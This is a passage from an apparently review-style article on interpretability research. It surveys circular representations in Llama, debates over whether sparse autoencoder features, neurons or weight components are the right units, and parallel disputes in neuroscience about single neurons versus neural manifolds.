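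The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the curve of outputs, searched for activations that would produce it, and checked whether those activations followed the curve of activations. In the table, deviation is the total distance between the steered outputs and the curve of ordinary outputs, so lower is better. Match measures how closely a path follows the curve of activations, and 1 is a perfect match.

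| Task | Deviation, curved path | Deviation, straight path | Match, path found in reverse | Match, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The advantage over straight lines is clear, but it doesn't show that the model has a continuous curve. The fitted curve passes close to the average for every answer, so a path from Monday to Thursday goes through Tuesday and Wednesday, where outputs that look like ordinary answers are unsurprising. Seven separate states joined by short straight lines would probably do nearly as well, since those lines are never more than 0.10 from a circle of radius 1. Mountain Car is more convincing evidence of a continuous curve because the car's position is itself continuous.

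It's also debatable whether the middle of the weekday circle is unnatural, because Gupta and colleagues found that Llama's activations move towards it when the model is uncertain about the day. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curve to questions with one right answer, so the curve leaves out these uncertain states. They acknowledge that their concepts were simple, with known values that appear directly in the output, and that the method is untested on behaviour such as refusing a request or flattering the user.

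### How Llama does calendar arithmetic

By layer 28, the model has nearly finished computing the answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), by a largely overlapping team, examines how Llama-3.1-8B reaches that answer. To find the month six months after August, Llama adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does not move halfway around the circle of months, even though small networks trained only on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, do calculate with circles.

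The researchers located the addition by searching for subspaces in which they could swap one quantity, such as the starting month, between two prompts. Just before layer 18's MLP block, they could swap the starting month and the number of months to add at the prompt's last token with over 95% success. Just after the block, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but they could now swap the answer. Yet they couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at this token until layers 22 to 25.

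More direct evidence came from swaps between different tasks. When the researchers copied the answer subspace from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt, Llama answered 14, the sum of 8 for August and 6. Sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers, even though both mean September and would share a position on a circle of months. Over 60% of the swaps from month prompts produced the expected sum, sometimes with an extra 100 added, and none produced a month. The swaps also helped explain some of Llama's mistakes. For "twenty months after October", Llama gave the wrong month even though it had often calculated the correct sum, 30.

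For this addition, Llama represents a number by its position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On a circle with period T, the number n has the angle 360° × n/T, so 14 is at 0° on the circle with period 2, 288° on the one with period 5, and 144° on the one with period 10. Feucht and colleagues learned the directions of these circles from ordinary addition. When they used these directions to change the sum in calendar questions, the answers shifted to the matching month, day or hour. However, they had to make the circles ten times their normal size, which suggests that the model doesn't rely on these circles alone.

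In layer 18's MLP block, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the adding. Turning them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while turning off all the others in the block reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period. A neuron with a period of 10, for example, responds the same way to 06:00 and 16:00. Each neuron contributes an arrow in the plane of its group's circle, and the more active the neuron is, the longer the arrow. The arrows in a group add up to one that points at the angle of the sum. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model's probability spreads to neighbouring answers.

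These findings are consistent with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day where it appears in the prompt, and Feucht and colleagues found a circle there too. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the answer after a circle had reappeared in the late layers. The addition takes place in between, on circles unrelated to the calendar. The account is detailed but covers only one model and one kind of question, and it does not explain how Llama converts 14 to February.

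### Where the shapes come from

The circle of months probably doesn't form to help a model do month arithmetic, because GPT-2 has one too and can't do the arithmetic. Recent work traces the circle to the text that models learn from, which would explain why Llama has one even if it doesn't use it to add.

Karkada and colleagues' explanation rests on a symmetry. A table of how often each pair of months appears together would look nearly the same if every month moved one place along the calendar. The best summary of such a table in a few dimensions consists of waves. For example, suppose that a month has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbour, 0.25 with the months two steps away, and 0 with the rest. The strength of a wave that completes m cycles in a year is then

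1 + cos(30° × m) + 0.5 × cos(60° × m)

This is 2.12 for one cycle, 1.25 for two, 0.50 for three and 0.25 for four. A network with only two dimensions separates the months best by keeping the one-cycle wave. Representing that wave takes a sine and a cosine, which together place the months on a circle.

The mathematics is closely related to that of the horseshoe. Slow waves produce a horseshoe when they run along a line with two ends, and a circle when they run around a closed cycle. Here, though, the network has learned the shape from the statistics of text, so the shape isn't an accident of plotting, whether or not any later layer uses it.

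Prieto and colleagues reach the same circle from discrete features in superposition, with their network that compresses lists of words. Each list consists of 10,000 ones and zeros that record which words are present in a passage. To restore word i, the network calculates

‖wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ

and sets negative results to zero. Here xᵢ is 1 if the word is present, wᵢ is its direction, bᵢ is a constant, and the sum covers all the other words. Overlaps with related words can make a large difference to the result. The network could hardly restore "Beatles" from a list that contained no other word, but the surrounding words improved the result in 81% of the test passages that mentioned the band.

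Penalising large weights, as most language model training does, encourages such overlaps. If 10,000 words each have a direction of length 1, the squares of the weights add up to 10,000. If the network instead projects the words onto the 1,000 dimensions in which they vary most, the squares add up to only 1,000.

For the months, this does derive geometry from discrete features. There are twelve features, each present or absent, and the overlaps between their directions form the circle. But the features are discrete because the researchers gave the network lists of words. The shape also comes from the correlations between features and the space available, rather than from individual features. As Prieto and colleagues enlarged the compressed layer, the months became perpendicular while the first ten Roman numerals were still arranged in order.

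Other shapes arise without correlated features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to work out the direction from one American city to another, such as north-west. They used 1,000 cities and showed each pair only once, so no cities tended to occur together. The network still learned a map, from which the researchers could read the coordinates of cities they had held back. Keeping only the two coordinates reduced accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. The network seems to have learned coordinates because subtracting them solves the task. Llama's number circles may be more like this map than like the circle of months, since Llama calculates with them. But text statistics could have shaped them too.

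Training data can't be the direct source of every shape either. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave a language model a long list of the words visited by a random walk across it. The model's activations formed a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. The words had no such relationship in the training data, so the model must have built this shape from their order in the prompt. When the researchers moved the activations along one direction of the sheet, the predicted position changed horizontally, with little vertical change.

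### What a successful intervention shows

If researchers replace a position on a curve and the output changes as they predicted, the network uses that information in that layer for that task. To show that the network also calculates by moving along the curve, they need a case where the alternative explanations predict different outputs. Feucht and colleagues had such a case in the sums 9 and 21, which are the same month on a circle but different points on a number line. If they had used only sums below 12, the circle and the number line would have been much harder to tell apart.

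Interventions seldom distinguish the feature explanation from the geometric one. Replacing Monday's angle with Thursday's also turns off a Monday feature and turns on a Thursday feature. The same was true when Gurnee and colleagues replaced one character count with another. Comparing straight and curved paths comes closer to distinguishing them, because a straight path mixes Monday with Thursday and skips the days between. But someone who treats weekdays as seven features could also follow the curved path, by turning on Tuesday and then Wednesday along the way. The failure of the straight path is therefore evidence against a single "later in the week" direction, but not against a set of features that covers the circle.

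Sutter and others warn that if the units researchers intervene on can be arbitrarily complicated, researchers can find meaningless solutions that still pass the test. Wurgaft and colleagues cite this warning and propose using only coordinates on manifolds fitted to naturally occurring activations. This restriction is sensible, but researchers also train SAEs on such activations, so it doesn't by itself favour curves over discrete features.

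## Are the discrete units in the network or in the method that finds them?

If the features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds are parts of the network, another SAE trained on the same network should find them too. Researchers have tested this by varying the SAE's size, random starting weights and training texts. Some features reappear each time, but many don't.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe an ideal, or "canonical", list of units as unique (there is no alternative list), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit consists of smaller ones). Such units would resemble what philosophers call natural kinds, categories that exist however anyone chooses to classify things. Leask and colleagues doubt that SAEs find them.

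### Feature splitting and compound features

A large SAE often has several specific features where a small one has a single general feature. Researchers call this feature splitting. In an example from Anthropic, a single feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting makes it hard to say how many features a network has, because the answer seems to depend on how many the researcher allows.

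Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A drop in error meant the features added information the smaller SAE lacked, while a rise meant they duplicated information it already had. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, and enlarging them adds new features as well as splitting existing ones.

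Large SAEs have a different problem, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two features. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one feature. Training penalises the number of active features, so it favours the nine combinations even though "blue" and "square" are more basic.

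To see whether real features were compounds of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of a 49,152-feature SAE. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. When the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked which of five features the parts belonged to, it answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the original directions, so features like "Einstein" may contain more than the pieces found so far.

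Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a canonical list of units, and that researchers should choose the size that suits their task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they leave open whether canonical units exist.

### The same data with a different start

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested uniqueness more directly. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible.

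An SAE has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it in an activation and one for rebuilding the activation from it. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single feature in the other SAE. That allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, which is close in a space where most directions are nearly perpendicular. Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP block of the small model Pythia-160m, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

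The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE evidently misses features that another run would have found.

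The overlap also depended on SAE settings unrelated to the network. It fell when the SAEs had more features or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. Standard ReLU SAEs agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than as a list of what the network "truly" uses. They also mention that different runs might straighten out a curved feature in different ways, and the dilution of manifolds across overlapping features would produce this kind of disagreement.

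### The atomic theory

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ask whether SAEs might vary like this even if a network does have basic features. They start by assuming that it does, in the sense that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from a list of M. They also assume that the features' directions are different enough that the activation determines which features are present and how strongly.

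They prove that this list is then unique in a fairly strong sense. No other list that describes the activations exactly can use fewer features per input, and any such list that is shorter must use at least twice as many for some inputs. The proof requires every combination of K features to occur, with enough variation in their strengths.

This requirement explains why "blue square" wouldn't be on the list. If the strengths of blue and square vary independently, some inputs are strongly blue and weakly square, and others are the reverse. A single direction can represent only one ratio of blue to square, so the nine combinations can't describe every input exactly. They are useful when the two strengths rise and fall together, or when some error is acceptable.

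Real SAEs tolerate error and are probably much too small to hold every atomic feature, or atom. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a further result, the recovery principle, about which atoms a small SAE will find. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the m most common. An SAE with m features, a suitable number of them active, and nearly the lowest possible error will recover every atom for which

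pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As the SAE grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms. If frequencies fall as 1/i², for example, T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m and the number of guaranteed atoms grows as √m, so doubling it takes an SAE four times as large. This is a weak guarantee, but SAEs trained on simulated data recovered far more atoms than it promises.

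The principle leads to three predictions:

- Many features in a small SAE should reappear in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
- A large enough SAE should have general and specific features side by side, such as "music" and "jazz". A general feature that disappears through splitting should come back as the SAE grows further.

Most researchers would not have expected the last of these, since they usually describe SAE features as becoming ever more specific.

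### Tests from 512 to 131,072 features

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole passage of text into one vector. For each model they trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, on about 90 million texts.

In the 4,096-feature SAEs, 72.6% of the features for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs, again with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When the researchers matched features by the texts that activated them instead of by direction, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

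SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. By comparison, the principal components of two collections shared at most 15%, and usually about 1%, so similarity between the collections doesn't easily explain the overlap between the SAEs.

For the third prediction, they used categories with a known hierarchy: the first letters of words, cities within countries and continents, and species within larger biological groups. At every level, the best single feature for a category was, on average, most accurate in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features.

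In the Gemini SAEs, a general feature for words beginning with "a" disappears and then returns as the number of features increases. With 512 features, one feature was active for at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, those beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 features, the nearest equivalent was active for all the "ah" words but for only 24% to 39% of the words in each of the other groups, which now had features of their own. With 131,072 features, one feature was again active for most of the words in every group, this time at least 93%, and there were also separate features for the four groups.

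Peng and colleagues call the features in the middle stage "molecules" because each mixes a general direction with a specific one. For example, the feature for "ab" was roughly 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a". They calculated these mixtures using the features of the largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, so the numbers describe how small SAEs relate to the largest one but can't establish that its features are atoms.

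### How far the results agree

Much of the difference between the 70% persistence rate and the 30% overlap comes from the size of the SAEs. Peng and colleagues also repeated Paulo and Belrose's experiment, changing only the random starting weights, and the overlap again fell as the SAEs grew.

| Activations | Features in each SAE | Shared between different starts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
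| Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Pythia-160m, MLP block | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, MLP block | 131,072 | 30% |

At 32,768 features, the two studies' results differ by only about 12 percentage points, and Paulo and Belrose used the stricter test, since Peng and colleagues compared only the directions used for rebuilding. Both sets of results are consistent with SAEs reliably finding a core of common features and differing on rarer ones. Paulo and Belrose's data fit this pattern only partly. All nine of their SAEs shared the most frequently active features, but many unmatched features were active more often than the shared ones.

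The similarity threshold may slightly overstate the evidence for the atomic theory. An even blend of two perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with each of them, so "blue square" would narrowly qualify as a match for "blue". Peng and colleagues checked for ambiguous matches by discarding any feature with more than one possible match. This hardly changed the overlap between SAEs trained on different texts, which was still 25% to 57%.

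The harder disagreement is about large SAEs, where Leask and colleagues found compounds and Peng and colleagues found that compounds break up. The number of active features may explain the difference. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs had between 35 and 44 features active on average, whatever their size, while Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active features in the smaller SAEs too, the "a" feature no longer disappeared in the middle sizes. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features.

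If so, training large GPT-2 SAEs with more active features could test the idea by showing whether "Einstein" splits into separate features. But allowing more active features isn't always better. With 128, the persistence of the 4,096-feature Gemini SAE fell from 72.6% to 58.7%, and Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap with more active features. Nobody knows the right number for a real network, which makes the theory harder to refute, because a researcher can always blame a failed prediction on the wrong K.

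The tests also leave out the network's computation. An embedding is the model's final output, so no later layer could use the atoms. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. So far, they have good evidence that SAEs converge on many of the same common features, and weaker evidence that a complete list of atoms underlies them.

### The return of the neuron

Neurons don't change when someone trains a different SAE. Researchers had mostly given up on them as units because so many seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition seemed to explain this, since a network with more features than neurons would have to spread its features across them.

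Several researchers returned to neurons in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features, and they used the neurons to trace circuits. The idea became widely known in October, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped establish the older view as a co-author of *Zoom In*.

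Cammarata now thinks researchers misinterpreted the original evidence. *Zoom In* described a car feature that spread into a set of dog neurons, apparently so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He also argues that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an article in MIT Technology Review.

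The essay's main experiment was to retrain InceptionV1 with now-standard architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata says 99% to 100% of them are in the improved model. Models across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things.

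Cammarata describes preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation count as separate "poles". By Cammarata's estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many apparent oddities come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

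Cammarata offers these percentages as a rough guide, noting that they depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. The explanation of the neuron's history is more informative than the score, because someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably have called the neuron polysemantic.

### Tests of what neurons do

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. For each token, the researchers switched off the 92.2% of these neurons with the weakest activations. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%.

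They then traced which parts of the network drive each neuron and which parts use its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested whether a language model could use it to predict the neuron's behaviour. Given only the description, the model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since even a description as loose as "American geography" might be enough to pick out the Colorado neuron's passages. In a harder test, the researchers replaced the neuron's strong activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable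 damage from switching off the neuron.

Later that month, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what each MLP neuron contributes as well as what activates it. They did so because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in another about who wrote one of the Gospels. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both.

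In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Its contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than trained classifiers.

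### Objections to neurons as units

Cammarata's essay drew both praise and criticism. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University told MIT Technology Review that it is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. But Potts had defended interpretability research in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, on the grounds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built. The studies that followed the essay partly answer the charge that it is only a hunch.

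According to the same account, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most advanced models. That could be true even if every neuron had a clear label, just as a list of a company's employees and their jobs wouldn't explain its decisions. Hilton's objection is about how much researchers understand, so it has less force against the claim that neurons are the right units. Complete understanding is no longer the main aim even at Anthropic, where the interpretability team has moved away from fully decomposing models and towards work that could help with safety soon (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

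The sparsity result may not generalise as well as it first seemed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, describes a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Tigges and colleagues had kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts. In the Gemma 3 family, which has no separate experts, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%. Although the share falls as models grow, the number of neurons needed per token rises about twentyfold, so an explanation of one prediction in a large model could still be very long.

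The LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that the results also depend on the texts used. A neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may behave differently on gibberish, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or on a pattern the model has to learn from the prompt. These cases matter because people want interpretability to warn them about behaviour they haven't seen before.

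A complete list of units for character counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku would also have to include more than neurons, because attention heads do most of the counting.

### Splitting up the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for units in a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes the weights as a sum of simple components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Suppose a layer doubles its first input and triples its second. Its weights are the sum of a doubling component and a tripling component. For the input (1, 0), a researcher could delete the tripling component without changing the output.

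This is appealing because the components are parts of the network itself, and one component can include parts of many neurons or attention heads. But the researcher still has to choose a measure of simplicity and run a search, so the doubts about size and random starts that apply to SAEs apply here too.

### Several inventories of discrete units

The claim that a network consists of discrete units can therefore mean at least four things. The units might be the features of a particular SAE, atoms that SAEs only approximate, neurons, or components of the weights. Evidence for one of these can be evidence against another. If a neuron responds to a V shape, for example, it is a mistake to describe it as a mixture of separate cat and car features. Testing it with V shapes that aren't part of a cat or a car would help to determine which description is right. So some of the disagreement is between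 researchers who all believe in discrete units.

Other conflicts are smaller than they look because the proposed units are in different parts of the network. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 MLP blocks, or about 459,000 in all, and they all write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Their output directions can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron represents only one concept. Cammarata could therefore be right that neurons don't mix unrelated concepts while superposition still occurs in the residual stream, on which researchers often train SAEs.

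A failure of SAEs does not by itself show that the geometric explanation is right. If two SAEs disagree, the network might contain a curve that they divide differently, or it might instead contain neurons or atoms that neither has found.

### If the quantities are continuous

Most of these inventories would change, SAE features most easily, if the network represented a continuous quantity, such as the angle of an edge, on a smooth ring. If the ring is perfectly even, a set of features spaced around it works just as well when rotated by any angle, so only the random initialization can determine where each feature goes. Unevenness in the data can fix their positions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line does this for character counts.

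Peng and colleagues think that atoms are compatible with manifolds. They show that a shape can arise simply because certain features tend to be active together, and that small sets of SAE features can reconstruct the manifolds for dates and colours. But on a smooth ring, atoms would probably stop being unique. If the ring surrounds the origin, no set of atoms in its plane can cover it, because feature strengths can't be negative and the theory allows at most two directions in any plane when inputs contain two or more features. If the ring's centre is away from the origin, three directions can enclose it, as a triangle encloses a circle. But the triangle can be rotated, so the ring doesn't determine a single set of three. The uniqueness proof doesn't cover this case because it requires atoms to occur in every combination, and none of these three would ever be active without at least one of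 the others.

Neurons would still be parts of the network, but their descriptions would have to change. A curve detector that responds to a narrow range of orientations arguably has one job, but that job makes sense only as part of a set of detectors that covers the full circle. Some of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama correspond less closely to ordinary concepts. A neuron that responds in the same way to 06:00 and 16:00 looks polysemantic until someone notices that its response repeats every ten hours.

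Components of the weights might handle continuous geometry best. If the days of the week lie on a circle, the rotation that takes Monday to Tuesday also takes Tuesday to Wednesday, and the same few weights would perform it at every point in between. Haiku's boundary heads also work by rotation. A method that recovered such a rotation as a single component would have found a discrete unit that acts on a continuous quantity.

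## How have neuroscience and cognitive science handled the same dispute?

Neuroscientists disagree about the brain in much the same way. In 2021, the philosopher David Barack and the neuroscientist John Krakauer named the two sides after earlier scientists. Charles Sherrington explained reflexes by tracing nerve pathways, and the Sherringtonian view explains cognition in terms of individual neurons and the specific connections between them. John Hopfield showed how a whole network can store a memory as a pattern that its activity settles into. The Hopfieldian view explains cognition as movement through a space of activity patterns, or as transformations from one such space to another.

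### First-level explainers

Both sides accept that single neurons and populations matter. According to Barack and Krakauer, the two sides disagree about the first-level explainers, the things an explanation of cognition should mention directly. If a ball breaks a window, for example, the ball's speed and hardness are first-level explainers. The throw is a second-level explainer, because it explains the speed. Sherringtonians put neurons and their connections at the first level, while Hopfieldians put spaces at the first level and neurons at the second.

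Barack and Krakauer illustrate the Sherringtonian view with a task in which monkeys watch a field of dots. Some dots move together to the left or right while the rest move randomly, and the monkey reports the shared direction by moving its eyes. Neurons in the visual area MT each respond to motion in a preferred direction. Neurons in another area, LIP, add up the difference between the signals for left and right until one total reaches a threshold. If right-preferring neurons fire 30 times a second and left-preferring neurons 20, the total for "right" grows by 10 a second and reaches a threshold of 5 in half a second. When fewer dots move together, the difference is smaller and the decision takes longer.

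On the Hopfieldian account of the same task, an MT neuron matters because it helps set the population's position in a space, and that position represents the speed and direction of the dots. Many LIP neurons don't add up evidence individually, but their combined activity does. This favours the Hopfieldian description, though a Sherringtonian could reply that the combined activity still comes from particular neurons with particular connections.

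Barack and Krakauer's main Hopfieldian example is a task in which monkeys remember two pictures in order. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to combinations of conditions differently from the sum of their responses to each condition. The population's activity varied along more independent dimensions on correct trials than on errors, and the difference disappeared when researchers left out these nonlinear responses. Barack and Krakauer conclude that the number of dimensions helps to explain the errors, and that Sherringtonians can't use this explanation because dimension is a property of the population. The second conclusion seems too strong, since anyone who knows every neuron's responses can calculate the dimension.

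### The exclusive-or problem

Exclusive-or (XOR) shows why extra dimensions can help. On a graph with the two inputs, A and B, as axes, no straight line separates the cases with exactly one input, (1, 0) and (0, 1), from (0, 0) and (1, 1). A third coordinate, equal to A × B, solves the problem, because the flat boundary

A + B − 2AB = ½

has the two correct cases on one side and the other two on the opposite side. A neuron that is active only when A and B occur together would supply this coordinate.

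Critics of the Sherringtonian view have often argued that single neurons can't compute exclusive-or. Barack and Krakauer concede that this is wrong. In their example, a neuron receives −1 from A and +1 from B, and fires if the absolute value of the sum is above 0.5. Either input alone makes it fire, but together they cancel. Researchers have also observed exclusive-or computations in single human neurons. Barack and Krakauer still object that a brain would need a dedicated arrangement for every such problem, which would amount to a giant look-up table.

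This objection is about the resources a circuit needs, but the geometric solution needs resources too, because each new dimension requires neurons that respond to the right combinations. Two ReLU neurons, one computing A − B and the other B − A, can also compute exclusive-or if a later neuron adds their outputs. Exclusive-or is therefore a reason for neurons to be nonlinear, but it doesn't favour geometric explanations over circuits.

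### Why Barack and Krakauer rank spaces first

Barack and Krakauer don't treat the two views as equals. One of their reasons concerns content, meaning what a brain state is about. They argue that in a Sherringtonian explanation only single neurons can have content. The thought that snow is white would then need its own neuron, or else separate neurons for "snow", "white" and "is", with nothing representing the whole thought. Waving for help and waving hello would also need separate circuits. But they say elsewhere that Sherringtonians can accept population codes if each neuron has a particular role. If a group of connected neurons can represent snow being white, most of the argument fails.

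They also argue that the Hopfieldian description covers more systems. One can describe any circuit as moving through a space of activity patterns, while some cognitive systems may have no description in terms of connections between neurons. This broader coverage is weak evidence for ranking spaces above circuits. Gravity explains a planet's orbit, even though one can also describe the orbit as a path through a space of positions and speeds.

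A better argument is that researchers can record different samples of neurons from a population and find the same paths through the population's activity space. This suggests that no particular neuron is essential. It doesn't show that the wiring is unimportant, because two layers with identical distances between their activations can still be followed by different computations.

Barack and Krakauer limit their claim by accepting that Sherringtonian explanations may suit the spinal cord, the brainstem and the sense organs, and that someone will have to explain how such circuits interact with Hopfieldian ones. They also say that Hopfieldians need a new theory of what paths through a space compute, so Barack and Krakauer's ranking depends partly on a theory that doesn't exist yet.

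### Place cells and grid cells

Some neurons have such clear roles that they seem to favour the Sherringtonian view. A place cell in a rat's hippocampus fires when the rat is at a particular location. A grid cell in a neighbouring area fires at many locations, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Barack and Krakauer reply that the population's space comes first and that learning shapes single cells to fit it.

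*A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* (Langdon, Genkin and Engel, 2023) gives some support to this reply. It reviews recordings from groups of grid cells, where each group's activity lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. When a rat moves to a new environment, the cells' firing patterns across the floor change, but each cell keeps its place on the torus. The torus remains during sleep, when researchers can't measure a tuning curve for location because the rat isn't exploring. Studying populations may also help explain why a single place cell's activity varies a lot between repeated trials. Some of this apparent noise may come from the population taking different paths across its manifold.

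The torus stays the same while outside input changes, so Langdon and colleagues think that connections among the cells probably hold it in place. They don't conclude that the wiring is secondary.

### Connections between patterns

Langdon and colleagues call manifolds and circuits "inseparable". A manifold on its own is a statistical summary whose shape can depend on the method used to find it, and it can't be used to predict the effect of changing a connection. Different wiring can also produce the same manifold. For example, modellers can produce the same ring of activity with either excitation between neighbouring neurons or a suitable pattern of inhibition.

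The two can meet in what mathematicians call low-rank connectivity. In the simplest case, the connection from neuron j to neuron i has strength mᵢnⱼ, where m and n are two lists with one number per neuron. If the network's current activity is y, the input that these connections produce is

m(n · y)

The network adds pattern m in proportion to how much of pattern n is present. This connection links two directions in activity space instead of two neurons. Several such connections make a small circuit hidden inside a large network.

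Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, developed a way to find these hidden, or latent, circuits. They fit the activity y of many neurons with the activity x of a few nodes:

y ≈ Qx

Each column of Q is one node's pattern across the neurons. The nodes excite and inhibit each other, receive the task's inputs, and must produce the correct behaviour. PCA and similar techniques also find patterns, but they don't model how the patterns interact or require them to produce the correct behaviour.

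They tested it on a task in which dots have both a colour and a direction of motion, and a cue says which of the two to judge. Red dots or rightward motion call for a "right" response, and green dots or leftward motion for "left". They trained an artificial network of 50 units, whose connections form loops, and fitted a latent circuit with eight nodes: two each for the cues, colours, directions of motion and choices. The latent circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity on new trials. In it, each cue inhibited the nodes for the feature to be ignored.

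Langdon and Engel fitted the latent circuit using only the network's activity, so they could check it against the network's connections. If W is the matrix of the network's connections, QᵀWQ gives the connections between the nodes' patterns. These connections had a correlation of 0.89 with those in the latent circuit.

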